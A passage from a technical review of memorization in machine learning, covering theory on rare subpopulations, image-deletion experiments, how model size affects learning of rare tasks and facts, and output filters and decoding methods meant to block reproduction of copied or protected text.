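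*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) strengthens the result about false alarms. They cite the compression method as a reason not to read the claim that memorization is necessary too broadly, because whether it is necessary can depend on the definition and on the form of the output.

That caution is justified for tracing, but it does little to weaken the bounds for clusters. Tracing concerns one bit per example, whether it was in the training set, while the cluster bounds concern up to d bits of its contents. The cluster bounds also hold however a model represents what it has learned, so random compression can't evade them. The compression method's main theorem shows only that the gap between training loss and loss on new data is preserved, and a useless model can have a small gap too. An appendix extends the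 result to the loss on new data itself.

### Information in the model and text in the output

The cluster bounds apply to any method that reduces the information a model holds about its examples. A model too small to hold the required bits can't be accurate on the sparse clusters, however a developer compresses it. Differential privacy also limits this information, so Brown and colleagues conclude that private training may have to give up accuracy on such tasks. The information an accurate model would need to keep is also the most sensitive kind, because it consists of details from examples unlike any others.

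But the bounds do not show that the information is easy to extract. The product of two very large primes determines both primes, yet finding them can take an impractical amount of computation. Similarly, a model might hold nearly all the information in an example in a form that no practical prompt could turn back into text.

Brown and colleagues tested simple models that had no such protection. They trained logistic regression models and neural networks on artificial data with fixed positions, then tried to reconstruct the singletons using only the models' responses to queries. One attack searched for an input that maximized the model's predicted probability for a given cluster. On average, the attacks recovered more than 97 percent of the singletons' bits. The experiment shows that the information can be easy to recover, but it doesn't show that this must be true for every accurate model.

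The bounds therefore don't rule out an output filter, since it removes no information from the weights. They also allow training methods that make a passage hard to recite but preserve what the model needs for new cases.

### From clusters to language models

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu apply their results to language models by analogy. A language model is a classifier in that it chooses the next token from a fixed list. It represents contexts as lists of numbers, and contexts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations and continuations. Natural data then look like a mixture of clusters, many of them rare. To predict well in a rare cluster, the model must recognize new members from a few examples, which is the problem the theorems cover.

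The weakest part of the analogy is the assumption that a model can't tell useful details from useless ones. In the proofs by Brown and colleagues, clusters are independent, so a learner can't use one to work out which details matter in another. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without independence, provided the learner still can't separate useful details from irrelevant ones. A language model often can, because it has seen millions of sentences that state the same fact in different words. It may have learned, for example, that the names of two drugs matter more than whether a paper uses "moreover" or "furthermore". If its internal representation has already dropped the wording, the bound applies only to the details that remain in that representation.

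This kind of help is least likely when the training data contains little about a whole field, as with a language that has few written texts. A model may then have too few examples to learn which differences in wording change the meaning, and it may have to keep more of each text to use any of it.

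## Removing memorized images from the training set

The theorems concern invented data, but Feldman and Zhang's *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* was the first direct test of the long-tail theory on real images. They measured how strongly image classifiers memorize each training image, deleted the most memorized images, trained new classifiers on the rest and checked how much accuracy fell.

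### Estimating the scores

Feldman's memorization score compares models trained with an image to models trained without it. Computing the score directly would mean deleting one image, retraining many times, putting the image back and repeating this for every other image. For a data set of 50,000 images, that would take millions of training runs.

Feldman and Zhang instead left a random 30 percent of the images out of each model's training set. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. About 2,800 of the CIFAR-100 models trained on any given image, and about 1,200 did not. The image's score is the share of the first group that labels it correctly minus the share of the second group that does. Feldman and Zhang also used these models to measure how much a training image affects a given test image, which they call its influence,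 by comparing how often the two groups labeled the test image correctly.

This still took a lot of computation. At the training speed they report, training the ImageNet models alone would have taken a machine with eight processors about 11 years. They published the scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and other researchers still use them as a reference, as in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026).

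The scores can understate memorization of duplicates, because a second example of the same kind lowers the score of both. When a random subset leaves out one of two nearly identical photographs, it still contains the other 70 percent of the time, so neither can score much above 0.3, however thoroughly the models memorize them. Feldman and Zhang's scores also missed duplicate pairs with conflicting labels. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) ranked images by how sharply a model's loss curves around them, and 36 of the top 60 in CIFAR-100 belonged to such pairs.

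### What the memorized images were worth

About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Images with scores near 0 look typical of their class, while those near 1 are a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled images. Deleting every image with a score of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, from about 73 percent. Deleting the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6 points.

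The difference of 0.8 points is small for some 400,000 photographs, but the comparison probably understates the value of the useful memorized images. A random third of ImageNet includes about a third of the memorized images, so the random deletion removed some of them too. The 3.4-point loss is also a net figure, because deleting mislabeled images probably helped while deleting atypical ones hurt. Still, most of the loss came from having less data, and this result alone would only weakly support the theory.

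### Test images that depend on one training image

The theory also predicts, more specifically, that a memorized singleton should help with new members of its own subpopulation and with little else. Feldman and Zhang therefore looked for strong pairs, each made up of a training image and a test image of the same class. The training image must have a memorization score of at least 0.25, and training on it must raise a model's chance of labeling the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

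| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images per class (approximate) | 6,000 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Strong pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one strong training partner | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

In ImageNet, 1,298 of the 1,462 affected test images depended this strongly on a single training image. MNIST had hardly any such cases. Handwritten digits vary little, and with thousands of examples per class, nearly every way of writing a 7 appears many times. This fits the theorem, in which the benefit of memorizing disappears once each subpopulation has enough examples.

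Feldman and Zhang then deleted the training images in CIFAR-100's strong pairs, which made up at most 2 percent of the training set. Accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72 to 45 percent, which accounts for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost. The deleted images had barely improved accuracy on the rest of the test set. This is much better evidence than the ImageNet deletion, because deleting a small part of the data had a large effect and the loss occurred where the theory predicts.

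Part of the 2.5-point difference is an artifact of CIFAR-100, which contains many near-duplicates and photographs taken together. When a training image's influence on a test image was above 0.4, the two were almost always a pair of this kind. Fewer than a fifth of the pairs had so much influence, but each contributes a lot, so they could account for a good part of the difference. Recognizing another photograph from the same shoot doesn't demonstrate skill on rare cases. In most of the other pairs, the two images look very similar but come from different sets of photographs, as the theory requires.

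### Deleting data and resisting memorization

Deleting an image removes everything a model could have learned from it, including general patterns. Suppressing memorization keeps the image in the training set but limits what the model retains, so the two methods may reduce capability differently.

Deleting memorized images also does not produce a model that resists memorizing. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training set. It identified 1.5 percent of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with one false alarm per 10,000 images from outside the training set. The team then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images and retrained. If the deletion had not affected the remaining images, the attack should have identified 0.1 percent of them, but it identified 0.6 percent because images that had been safe were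 now exposed. The team ruled out noise, duplicates, the smaller data set and limited model capacity as explanations, and suggested that some ordinary images become outliers when more extreme ones are gone. Feldman and Zhang's retrained classifiers had probably memorized a new set of images in the same way.

Researchers can also keep the data fixed and add memorization. *ResMem* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a small network, recorded its error on every training example, and then corrected each new prediction using the errors for the most similar training examples. This improved results on new data for both CIFAR-100 and a collection of web text. The experiment isolates the value of memorization better than deleting images does, although the lookup also lets the small network represent patterns it could not alone.

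Deleting memorized examples can even improve a model. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They trained a model on COCO, a collection of captioned photos, then deleted the most memorized pairs and retrained. Deleting up to 100 pairs raised accuracy on an image-recognition test. Beyond that, accuracy fell faster than it did with random deletion, and somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs it dropped below the level reached with random deletion. They think the first pairs deleted mostly had wrong captions, while later ones had atypical but valid images. If so, a high memorization score can help a developer find bad examples, and the theorem's assumption that nobody can tell them from useful ones is too pessimistic for this kind of data.

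Training with five different captions per image instead of one also reduced memorization, without deleting any images. The average memorization score fell slightly, from 0.438 to 0.423, and accuracy rose from 63.1 to 64.9 percent. Extra captions probably make it easier for a model to separate an image's content from one annotator's wording.

### Penalizing the recognition of individual images

Becker and colleagues tested suppression more directly, using the random labels described earlier. They attached an extra layer to the network's last internal representation and trained only that layer to predict each image's random label, while the rest of the network learned the real classes. On ImageNet, the extra layer predicted the correct random label, out of 100,000 possible labels, for about 70 percent of the images. The network had therefore kept enough detail to identify most photographs individually,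 though its own training had not required this. They then used the penalty to adjust the network so that the extra layer would fail.

With the penalty, accuracy rose on the full ImageNet and fell on CIFAR-100. On the long-tailed version of ImageNet, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, and results for larger classes were mixed. Test images that duplicated training images explain part of the loss on CIFAR-100, since the penalty did less harm on a version in which other researchers had replaced them. Becker and colleagues conclude that reduced memorization and better generalization are not directly linked.

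They also question Feldman's score. Across the images of CIFAR-100, it had a correlation of only 0.08 with their measure, although repeated estimates of their measure agreed closely with each other. They argue that Feldman's score measures generalization rather than memorization. A modern network gets nearly all its training images right, so an image's score is close to 1 minus the chance that a model gets the image right without having trained on it. An image scores high when its label is hard to predict from the rest of the data.

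This description is accurate, and Feldman and Zhang note the same relationship. It does little to weaken the theory, because the theorem covers only labels that can't be learned from the rest of the data. But the low correlation shows that needing an image to learn its label is different from being able to recognize the image, so a method may reduce recognition without removing label memorization.

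On CIFAR-100, the penalty seems to have increased label memorization while reducing recognition. It left accuracy on training images unchanged but lowered accuracy on new ones, and the average Feldman score is essentially the gap between the two. The drop in accuracy is therefore poor evidence about whether suppressing label memorization hurts performance. On the full ImageNet, average accuracy fell on training images and rose on new ones, so label memorization did decrease. The long-tailed experiment is the most relevant to rare cases, and there the suppression lowered accuracy on classes with few images.

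### Memorized exceptions to a bad rule

Memorizing rare examples can also make a model worse on rare cases. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) explains this with pictures of cows and camels. Suppose that 90 percent of the training images show cows on grass or camels on sand, and the rest show the opposite. A network first learns to judge by the background, because that is easier than learning the animals' shapes. This rule fails on the other 10 percent. To fit those images, the network would have to learn what cows and camels look like, unless the images contain distinctive details that let it memorize each one. If it memorizes them, its training error reaches zero, and no error remains to make it learn the animals' shapes.

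For a simplified version of this problem, Bayat and colleagues proved that a linear model can label all its training data perfectly and still classify almost every new example by its background. Such a model would label a new cow on sand as a camel, even though it labeled the cows on sand in its training data correctly. They cite a similar shortcut in medicine, where networks built to detect COVID-19 from X-rays relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down.

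Their remedy keeps every example but changes the training loss. An auxiliary model predicts each example's label without having trained on that example. If the prediction is wrong, the new loss gives the example more weight, which pushes the main network toward a rule that covers it. The table compares this method with standard training on two data sets, Waterbirds (water and land birds, mostly on matching backgrounds) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities).

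| | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds, new method | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA, standard training | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| CelebA, new method | 92.4% | 90.5% |

On Waterbirds, the method also reduced memorization, most clearly for birds on the unusual background. With less memorization, results were much better on uncommon cases and somewhat worse on average, the opposite of what we would expect from Feldman's theorem.

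The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of rare case. A cow on sand is still shaped like a cow, so a better rule would cover it, whereas Feldman's model assumes that no available rule covers a singleton. Bayat and colleagues accept that memorization can be essential in some cases. A developer would need to know which kind of rare case a model faces, and a deletion test could be misleading. In the extreme case that Bayat and colleagues analyze, deleting the memorized cows on sand would not reduce accuracy on new images, since the model doesn't use them to classify those images, but with a different training method they would be the most informative images in the set.

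### Combining two rare things

Deletion tests may also miss a benefit of memorization, because ordinary test sets contain few cases that combine several rare features. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* studies such cases. Its theory covers linear models, in which each feature of an example adds a fixed amount to the answer. If a rare feature appears only once, alongside common features whose contributions the model has already learned, the model can attribute the rest of the answer to the rare feature. It can then handle a new example that contains two rare features, even if they never appeared together in training.

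In the experiment, a network received three images and had to predict the sum of their values. Most images were MNIST digits, but ten were characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten symbols. Each character had a value from 0 to 9 and appeared once in the training data. Each test example contained two of these characters.

Networks that processed each of the three images separately and added up the results had a test loss of 0.18 when they memorized the training data. With strong weight decay, a common form of regularization that pulls weights toward zero, the test loss was 2.87, about 16 times as high. The training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0245, so a developer watching only that number could easily have missed the damage. Memorization alone did not ensure a low test loss, however. A network that mixed the images together from its first layer had a test loss of about 23 with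 or without weight decay.

The ten characters can form 45 pairs, and each memorized item is more useful when it can combine with more of the others. If a language model can combine facts in this way, memorizing rare facts could similarly help it answer a question about a patient who has a rare disease and takes a rarely prescribed drug. The experiment is only a first step toward showing that, because it tested the networks on the same ten drawings they had trained on rather than new drawings of the same characters, and because strong weight decay can impair a network in ways other than preventing memorization.

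## Rare tasks and rare facts in language models

A language model can fail on a rare case because it lacks a skill the case requires, such as using the grammar of a language with few written texts, or a fact, such as how two rarely prescribed drugs interact. Either way, the training data contain only a few relevant examples, and the model has to retain what it learned from one until the next appears.

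### Why small models miss rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, asked why larger models acquire rare skills that smaller ones never do, however long they train. They began with a simple model whose behavior they could calculate. It learns several tasks at once, and each task consists of features, which are directions in the input that help predict the answer. A feature's strength is the amount of the answer it explains. A model of width N has room for N features, and Huang and colleagues proved that the lowest average error comes from keeping the N features with the highest utility:

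utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose there are three tasks, each with three features of strength 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The table gives the utility of each feature.

| Task and its share of the data | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 80% | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.089 |
| B, 15% | 0.150 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| C, 5% | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

A model with room for four features keeps all three from task A and one from task B. Task C's main feature is nine times as strong as A's third, but A is 16 times as common, so the model keeps A's third feature instead. It explains 91 percent of what there is to explain across the three tasks, but none of task C. The model has enough room for task C and would learn it completely if it trained on that task alone.

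The rule also puts complex tasks at a disadvantage. If a task's answer depends on many weak features, each feature ranks low, and a task that is both rare and complex ranks last. More training did not help in simulations with 32 tasks. Huang and colleagues trained some models for a million steps instead of 100,000, and the tasks that had ranked too low to be learned stayed unlearned.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

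To explain how training produces this ranking, Huang and colleagues analyzed a single artificial neuron that two tasks compete for. A rare example turns the neuron slightly toward the rare task, and every common example after it turns the neuron back. Each common update multiplies what the neuron has retained of the rare task by about 1 − 2η, where η is the size of a training step. If η is 0.01 and 100 common examples separate two rare ones, about 13 percent remains when the second arrives, so the neuron has to learn the rare task almost from the beginning each time.

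In a larger model, common tasks interfere less with what the model learns from rare examples. The size of an update depends on the remaining error, and a model with plenty of room soon has little error left on common tasks. Huang and colleagues proved that the combined update from those tasks is at most a constant times the square root of what the model has yet to explain about them. Cutting the unexplained part to a hundredth cuts this limit to a tenth. What the model learned from a rare example is then more likely to survive until the next one.

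They tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then reintroducing it in one batch with enough examples to make up for those the model had missed. This changed only the gaps between rare examples, not their total number. Narrow models learned some of the task at each reintroduction and forgot nearly all of it before the next, while wide models kept most of what they had learned and built on it.

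### New tasks in real pretraining

Huang and colleagues then repeated the test in OLMo, an open family of language models. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, to which they added two tasks that the text was very unlikely to contain. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by one of two label words, which indicates whether the first number is smaller. In the addition task, two tokens are followed by a third that stands for the sum of their numbers, with 100 subtracted if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers used half for training and half for testing, so a model could do well on the test only by working out the hidden numbers.

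The tasks' frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Over a run of 50,000 batches, a task at the lowest frequency appears in about 5,000 examples, or one for each training pair.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did and answered more of the unseen pairs correctly. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models that predicted ordinary text equally well were about equally good at the task, whatever their size. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones kept improving. Larger models also did better for the same amount of computation. The addition task was harder, and only larger models with frequent addition examples in training went from memorizing training pairs to solving new ones.

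Measurements inside the models support the explanation. Huang and colleagues measured how similar the update that ordinary text produced in the relevant neurons was to the update that would most improve the comparison task. A similarity of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the model with 20 million parameters, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely (± 0.09), so ordinary text kept disturbing what the neurons had learned about the task. In the model with 1 billion parameters, it averaged less than 0.0001 (± 0.02).

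They also varied the gaps between examples while keeping the total the same, adding one example to every batch, ten to every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 to every hundredth. Longer gaps led to worse results. This is the best evidence that retention matters, because model size and frequency did not change, though bunching examples together may have other effects.

In the experiment, traces of individual examples accumulate until the model finds a rule that covers pairs it has never seen, whereas in Feldman's theorem a memorized example helps only with others from its own subpopulation. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization can be a step toward generalization on rare tasks. Their evidence comes from two artificial tasks and models of modest size. They see their account as complementing others, such as the view that small models cannot represent some solutions at all.

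Facts seem to fade in a similar way. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work that inserted fictional facts during pretraining. Each exposure slightly raised the probability the model assigned to a fact, and the gain gradually decayed unless the fact appeared again. Placing sensitive text early in training relies on this decay, but any rare fact that appears only in that text would fade too.

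### Rules and exceptions in one network

The comparison task has a hidden rule, but many rare facts follow no rule, so a model has to store them as exceptions. The Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues represents these exceptions as random labels, which make up a fraction ε of the training data.

Whether a network with a fixed representation can handle both the rule and the exceptions depends on two parts of that representation. One part, of strength μ₁², can express the rule, and the other, of strength μ⋆², can tell individual examples apart. With a squared-error loss, the regularization that is best for applying the rule is

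λ = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²

or practically none if this is negative. When λ is zero, the network learns the rule as well as any such network can and still recalls every fact. This happens at only one balance between the parts. If 10 percent of labels are random, the storage part must be 0.94 times as strong as the rule part, and if 20 percent are random, 1.45 times. With a weaker storage part, a developer who tunes for the rule has to regularize, which erases some facts. With a stronger one, the network keeps all the facts but applies the rule less well.

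Learned representations ease this conflict, as the CIFAR-10 experiment shows. Farné and colleagues trained networks on 6,144 small photographs in which cats and dogs had consistent labels and 1,228 cars had random ones. They then froze each network's representation and refitted only its last layer, at many strengths of regularization. With a random, untrained representation, the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs failed to reproduce many of the cars' labels. With the representation learned by a four-layer network, the best setting still reproduced all of them.

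This makes it plausible that a language model can store rare facts without losing general skill, but size alone may not ensure it. Badhe and colleagues cite work by Barron and White in which low-capacity models tended to learn rules rather than facts, while larger ones stored facts and became worse at extending the rules.

### How much room there is

Morris and colleagues estimate that language models can store only 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The amount a model stored stopped growing at the same number of bits however much data it received. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

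If the estimate holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, so it would have one bit of storage for roughly every 500 tokens. The model therefore can't store anything specific to most of the text, and whatever it stores about a much-copied web page takes up space it could have used for something else.

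### Storing a fact without reciting its source

Suppression would do little harm if models could store facts without becoming able to recite the passages that state them. The FictionalQA experiment of Kirchenbauer and colleagues is the most direct test. Each of its roughly 100 invented events has a fact sheet, a structured list of facts, and documents in the five styles. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document. They left a third of the events out of training in one version of the experiment, some documents about every event in another, and a whole style in others.

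After long enough training, models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of documents they had trained on, but hardly ever those of documents they had not seen. The researchers then looked at the first 500 training steps, when the models went through the documents fewer than five times and even the strongest could not yet recite all the endings. In those steps, the models already became better at predicting unseen documents about the same events, and their accuracy on four-choice questions rose, most of all in the larger models.

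The fact sheets helped the models least with the questions, even though the models memorized them most thoroughly. The models soon predicted the sheets they had trained on almost perfectly but improved little on unseen ones.

Two things weaken this contrast. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models saw each sheet more often. The poor result may therefore be due to repetition as well as the list format. Accuracy also rose almost as much on questions about events the models had never trained on, so the researchers suspect that general familiarity with the invented material explains part of the gain. Training on web text alone produced no gain.

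Morris and colleagues provide separate evidence that a model can store information it does not reproduce. For some of their models, a simple test identified whether a passage had been in the training data with a score of 0.97 (guessing scores 0.5), although the prefix test extracted none of those passages. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. These experiments did not test whether the stored information included rare facts.

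### How recall falls with frequency

The most detailed recent measurements come from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references existed and were relevant. As a stand-in for a topic's frequency in the training data, they used the number of scholarly works about it, which ranged from about 1.2 million for climate change to 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas. For 16 models of known size, this formula fitted the scores, which run from 0 to 1:

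quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Model size and topic frequency together accounted for 60 percent of the variation. In this fit, a model with ten times as many parameters does as well on a topic with roughly a thousandth as many works.

Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, compared with 0.90 on climate change. By the formula, a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of frequency. The request for ten references was harder for rural dropout, where ten is almost a third of the literature, and this model's scores hardly correlated with frequency across all 24 topics. Across models, though, the correlation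 was positive for 37 of 38, with a median of 0.55.

A second measurement, the citation counts of references the models got right, avoids the problem of small topics. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. Larger models correctly produce less-cited references, as the ranking rule predicts. However, the study is correlational and was done without access to the models' training data.

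Other work finds the same pattern for facts about people, places and things. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier result that BLOOM models' accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. It also cites evidence that popular knowledge can suppress related but less popular knowledge, which resembles the competition between tasks.

However, the number of times an entity is mentioned only partly predicts whether a model recalls facts about it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models with public training data and found that accuracy depends on both how often an entity appears and how often the particular form of its name appears. A model might therefore answer a question about a drug correctly when the question uses the drug's usual name but fail when it uses an uncommon brand name. In *LMEnt* (2025),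 a model with 1 billion parameters recalled frequent facts better, but frequency alone did not determine which facts it learned and forgot.

A model can also store a fact in its weights and still fail to output it. Badhe and colleagues point out that common sampling methods discard improbable tokens, which may include the correct token for a rare fact. Text in the prompt can make up for weak memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that models rely more on the prompt and less on memory when a fact's subject is rare, though this varies between models.

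### What suppression could free or take away

The ranking rule and the overwriting of rare examples suggest what each suppression method would do, though none of these experiments tested one.

Methods that limit the influence of single examples, such as differentially private training and strong regularization, should reduce a model's capacity for rare cases. A model can still learn a common task from thousands of examples when each has less influence, but a rare task has only a few. Random noise added during training may also erase what the model retained from one rare example before the next appears. Choosing a smaller model also reduces recitation, but it loses the lowest-ranked features first.

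An output filter doesn't change how much capacity is available, since the recited passages stay in the weights. Unlearning removes them, but only after training has settled which features the model keeps. Unless training continues, the model doesn't use the freed capacity for rare tasks or facts, and the edit may delete facts as well. The effect of skipping some tokens during training is less clear. It could save the capacity used to store exact wording, but a fact stated only once is lost if training skips the token that states it.

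Deleting exact duplicates is the most promising way to free capacity. When a software license appears thousands of times in the training data, even minor features of its wording can outrank the main feature of a rare task. Removing the copies lowers the rank of those features and also prevents updates that would overwrite what the model learned from rare examples. Deleting near-duplicates as well could do harm, because they may include the second and third descriptions of a rare fact.

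Capacity freed by suppressing memorization may go to common tasks before rare ones. In the three-task example, a model with room for three features keeps two from task A and one from task B. If suppression makes room for a fourth, the model adds A's third feature, and it keeps nothing from task C until there is room for a fifth. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be more efficient than enlarging the model. If task C made up 10 percent of the data instead of 5, and task A 75 instead of 80, C's main feature would take the fourth place. To raise a rare task's frequency without adding recitation, a developer should add texts that express the rare knowledge in different words rather than repeat the same passages.

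## Blocking copied text at the output

An output filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it can reduce capability only by blocking text that the user needs. How often that happens depends on how the filter recognizes a copy.

### Filtering a sentence word by word

The simplest filter rejects a finished answer if it matches protected text. But a model that assigns very high probability to a memorized passage will produce the same passage at every retry, and the user gets no answer. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes MemFree decoding, which avoids this by checking each token before adding it to the output. If the token would complete a sequence of n tokens (an n-gram) that is in an index of protected text, the software picks a different token.

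Suppose the index covers a novel with the sentence "The lighthouse keeper counted eleven gulls before breakfast." For simplicity, let every word be one token and n be five. A user types "The lighthouse keeper", and the model has memorized the rest.

| Model's next word | Last five words | In the index? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| counted | (only four words so far) | – | kept |
| eleven | The lighthouse keeper counted eleven | yes | replaced with "twelve" |
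| gulls | lighthouse keeper counted twelve gulls | no | kept |
| before | keeper counted twelve gulls before | no | kept |
| breakfast | counted twelve gulls before breakfast | no | kept |

The output differs from the novel by one word. If the model keeps copying, the filter can't find another match until "twelve" is no longer among the last five words.

Ippolito and colleagues set n to 10 and indexed the Pile, the training set of the GPT-Neo models. They stored only 10-grams that occur at least ten times in it, since models mostly memorize repeated text. To save more space, they used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. To store a 10-gram, the software uses seven functions to convert it into positions in the row and sets the bits there to one. To look up a 10-gram, it calculates the positions the same way and reports a match if all the bits there are one. The filter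 never misses a stored 10-gram, but it wrongly flags about 1 percent of the others because stored entries happen to have set the same bits. It took up 1.6 gigabytes for 800 gigabytes of text, and 10,000 lookups took about 50 milliseconds.

The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model exactly reproduced more than 12,000 test passages without the filter and only four with it. Those four were too infrequent to be in the index. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five substitutions.

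### Copies with a few changes

Most readers would still call the altered lighthouse sentence a copy. Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree partly to show that blocking every exact copy does not prevent copying. When MemFree blocked the exact text, the models sometimes produced the same passage with a misspelling, a changed punctuation mark or an extra space. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter that blocked matches of about 150 characters. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the video game Quake, but Copilot completed it when the researchers gave the variables French names or put a comment mark in front of each line.

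*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how much copying an exact-match test misses. It counts a 50-token passage as extracted if the model has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it with no more than five token edits. There are too many near-copies to check one by one, so the method keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of the final ones that are within five edits of the original. The result is a minimum because the method can miss some near-copies.

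For OLMo 2 32B and Wikipedia passages from its training data, counting near-copies as well as exact copies raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 4,324 of the passages tested, about 39 percent, were extractable, and an exact-match test would have missed 1,606 of them. Given the opening of one of these missed passages, the model had about a 9 percent chance on average of producing a near-copy, and for one passage the chance was 86 percent. Many of the differences from the original text were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

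These figures are for models without a filter, but they suggest that a filter may achieve little. If MemFree makes one substitution in every ten tokens, a 50-token copy has about five edits and can still count as extracted. But the model often generates different text after the first substitution, and MemFree reduced similarity to the original in most cases where it had been high. A developer can catch more near-copies by ignoring spaces and punctuation or by matching shorter sequences, but shorter sequences also match more ordinary phrases.

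### Comparing with a model that never saw the work

A different approach looks at probabilities instead of matching strings. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a standard called near access-freeness. It compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the protected work. The model meets the standard if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output distribution differs from the safe model's by at most k bits. In the stricter of two versions, this implies:

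P(model's output copies the work) ≤ 2ᵏ × P(safe model's output copies the work)

Suppose the safe model would write a certain 50-token passage only by accident, with an average chance of 1 in 8 per token. Its probability for the whole passage is 2⁻¹⁵⁰. If k is 30, the protected model's probability can't exceed 2⁻¹²⁰, which is still practically zero. The other version limits the average difference instead of the largest one, and it gives a similar guarantee only if the difference is rarely far from its average.

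The standard doesn't restrict what the weights contain. Vyas and colleagues note that a model could store its entire training set and still comply, as long as its outputs stay close to the safe model's. Such a model would completely fail to satisfy differential privacy.

The standard also has no separate rule for facts. A fact counts toward the limit according to how much less likely the safe model is to state it. If a person's birthday appears only in the protected work, the safe model can do no better than a 1 in 365 guess, so stating the birthday uses about 8.5 bits, well within a limit of 30. A list of twenty such birthdays uses about 170 bits, so the standard rules it out just as it rules out a copied passage. Stating the drug interaction would use very few bits, because a safe model trained without one of the two papers has still seen the other. The standard therefore restricts long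 answers made up of facts from a single source.

Vyas and colleagues meet the standard by splitting the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, training a model on each half, and combining the models' outputs. For each protected work, at least one model was trained without it. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) develops this into a decoding method, CP-Fuse, which favors text to which both models assign about equal probability. Both methods need two specially trained models, and a popular novel is hard to confine to one half of the data when other documents quote it.

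He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, avoid the split by using a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Their method pairs it with a more capable "risky" model and, at each step, picks the distribution closest to the risky model's that stays within a set distance of the safe model's:

p(token) ∝ p_safe(token)ʷ × p_risky(token)¹⁻ʷ

The weight w is zero when the two models agree closely enough, and rises when they don't. Suppose only two words are possible, and the risky model gives the first a probability of 99 percent while the safe model gives it 1 percent. With w at 0.5, each word gets 50 percent. Over fifty such steps in a row, the chance of reproducing a memorized passage is about 1 in 10¹⁵.

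A rare fact might also come out wrong half the time under this rule. The method reduces that problem by carrying over unused allowance from steps where the models' predictions agree and using it where they differ. The allowance can then cover one surprising name in an ordinary sentence, but not a long run of surprising words. If the prompt looks memorized, the method starts with a smaller allowance, because copying tends to begin early in the output.

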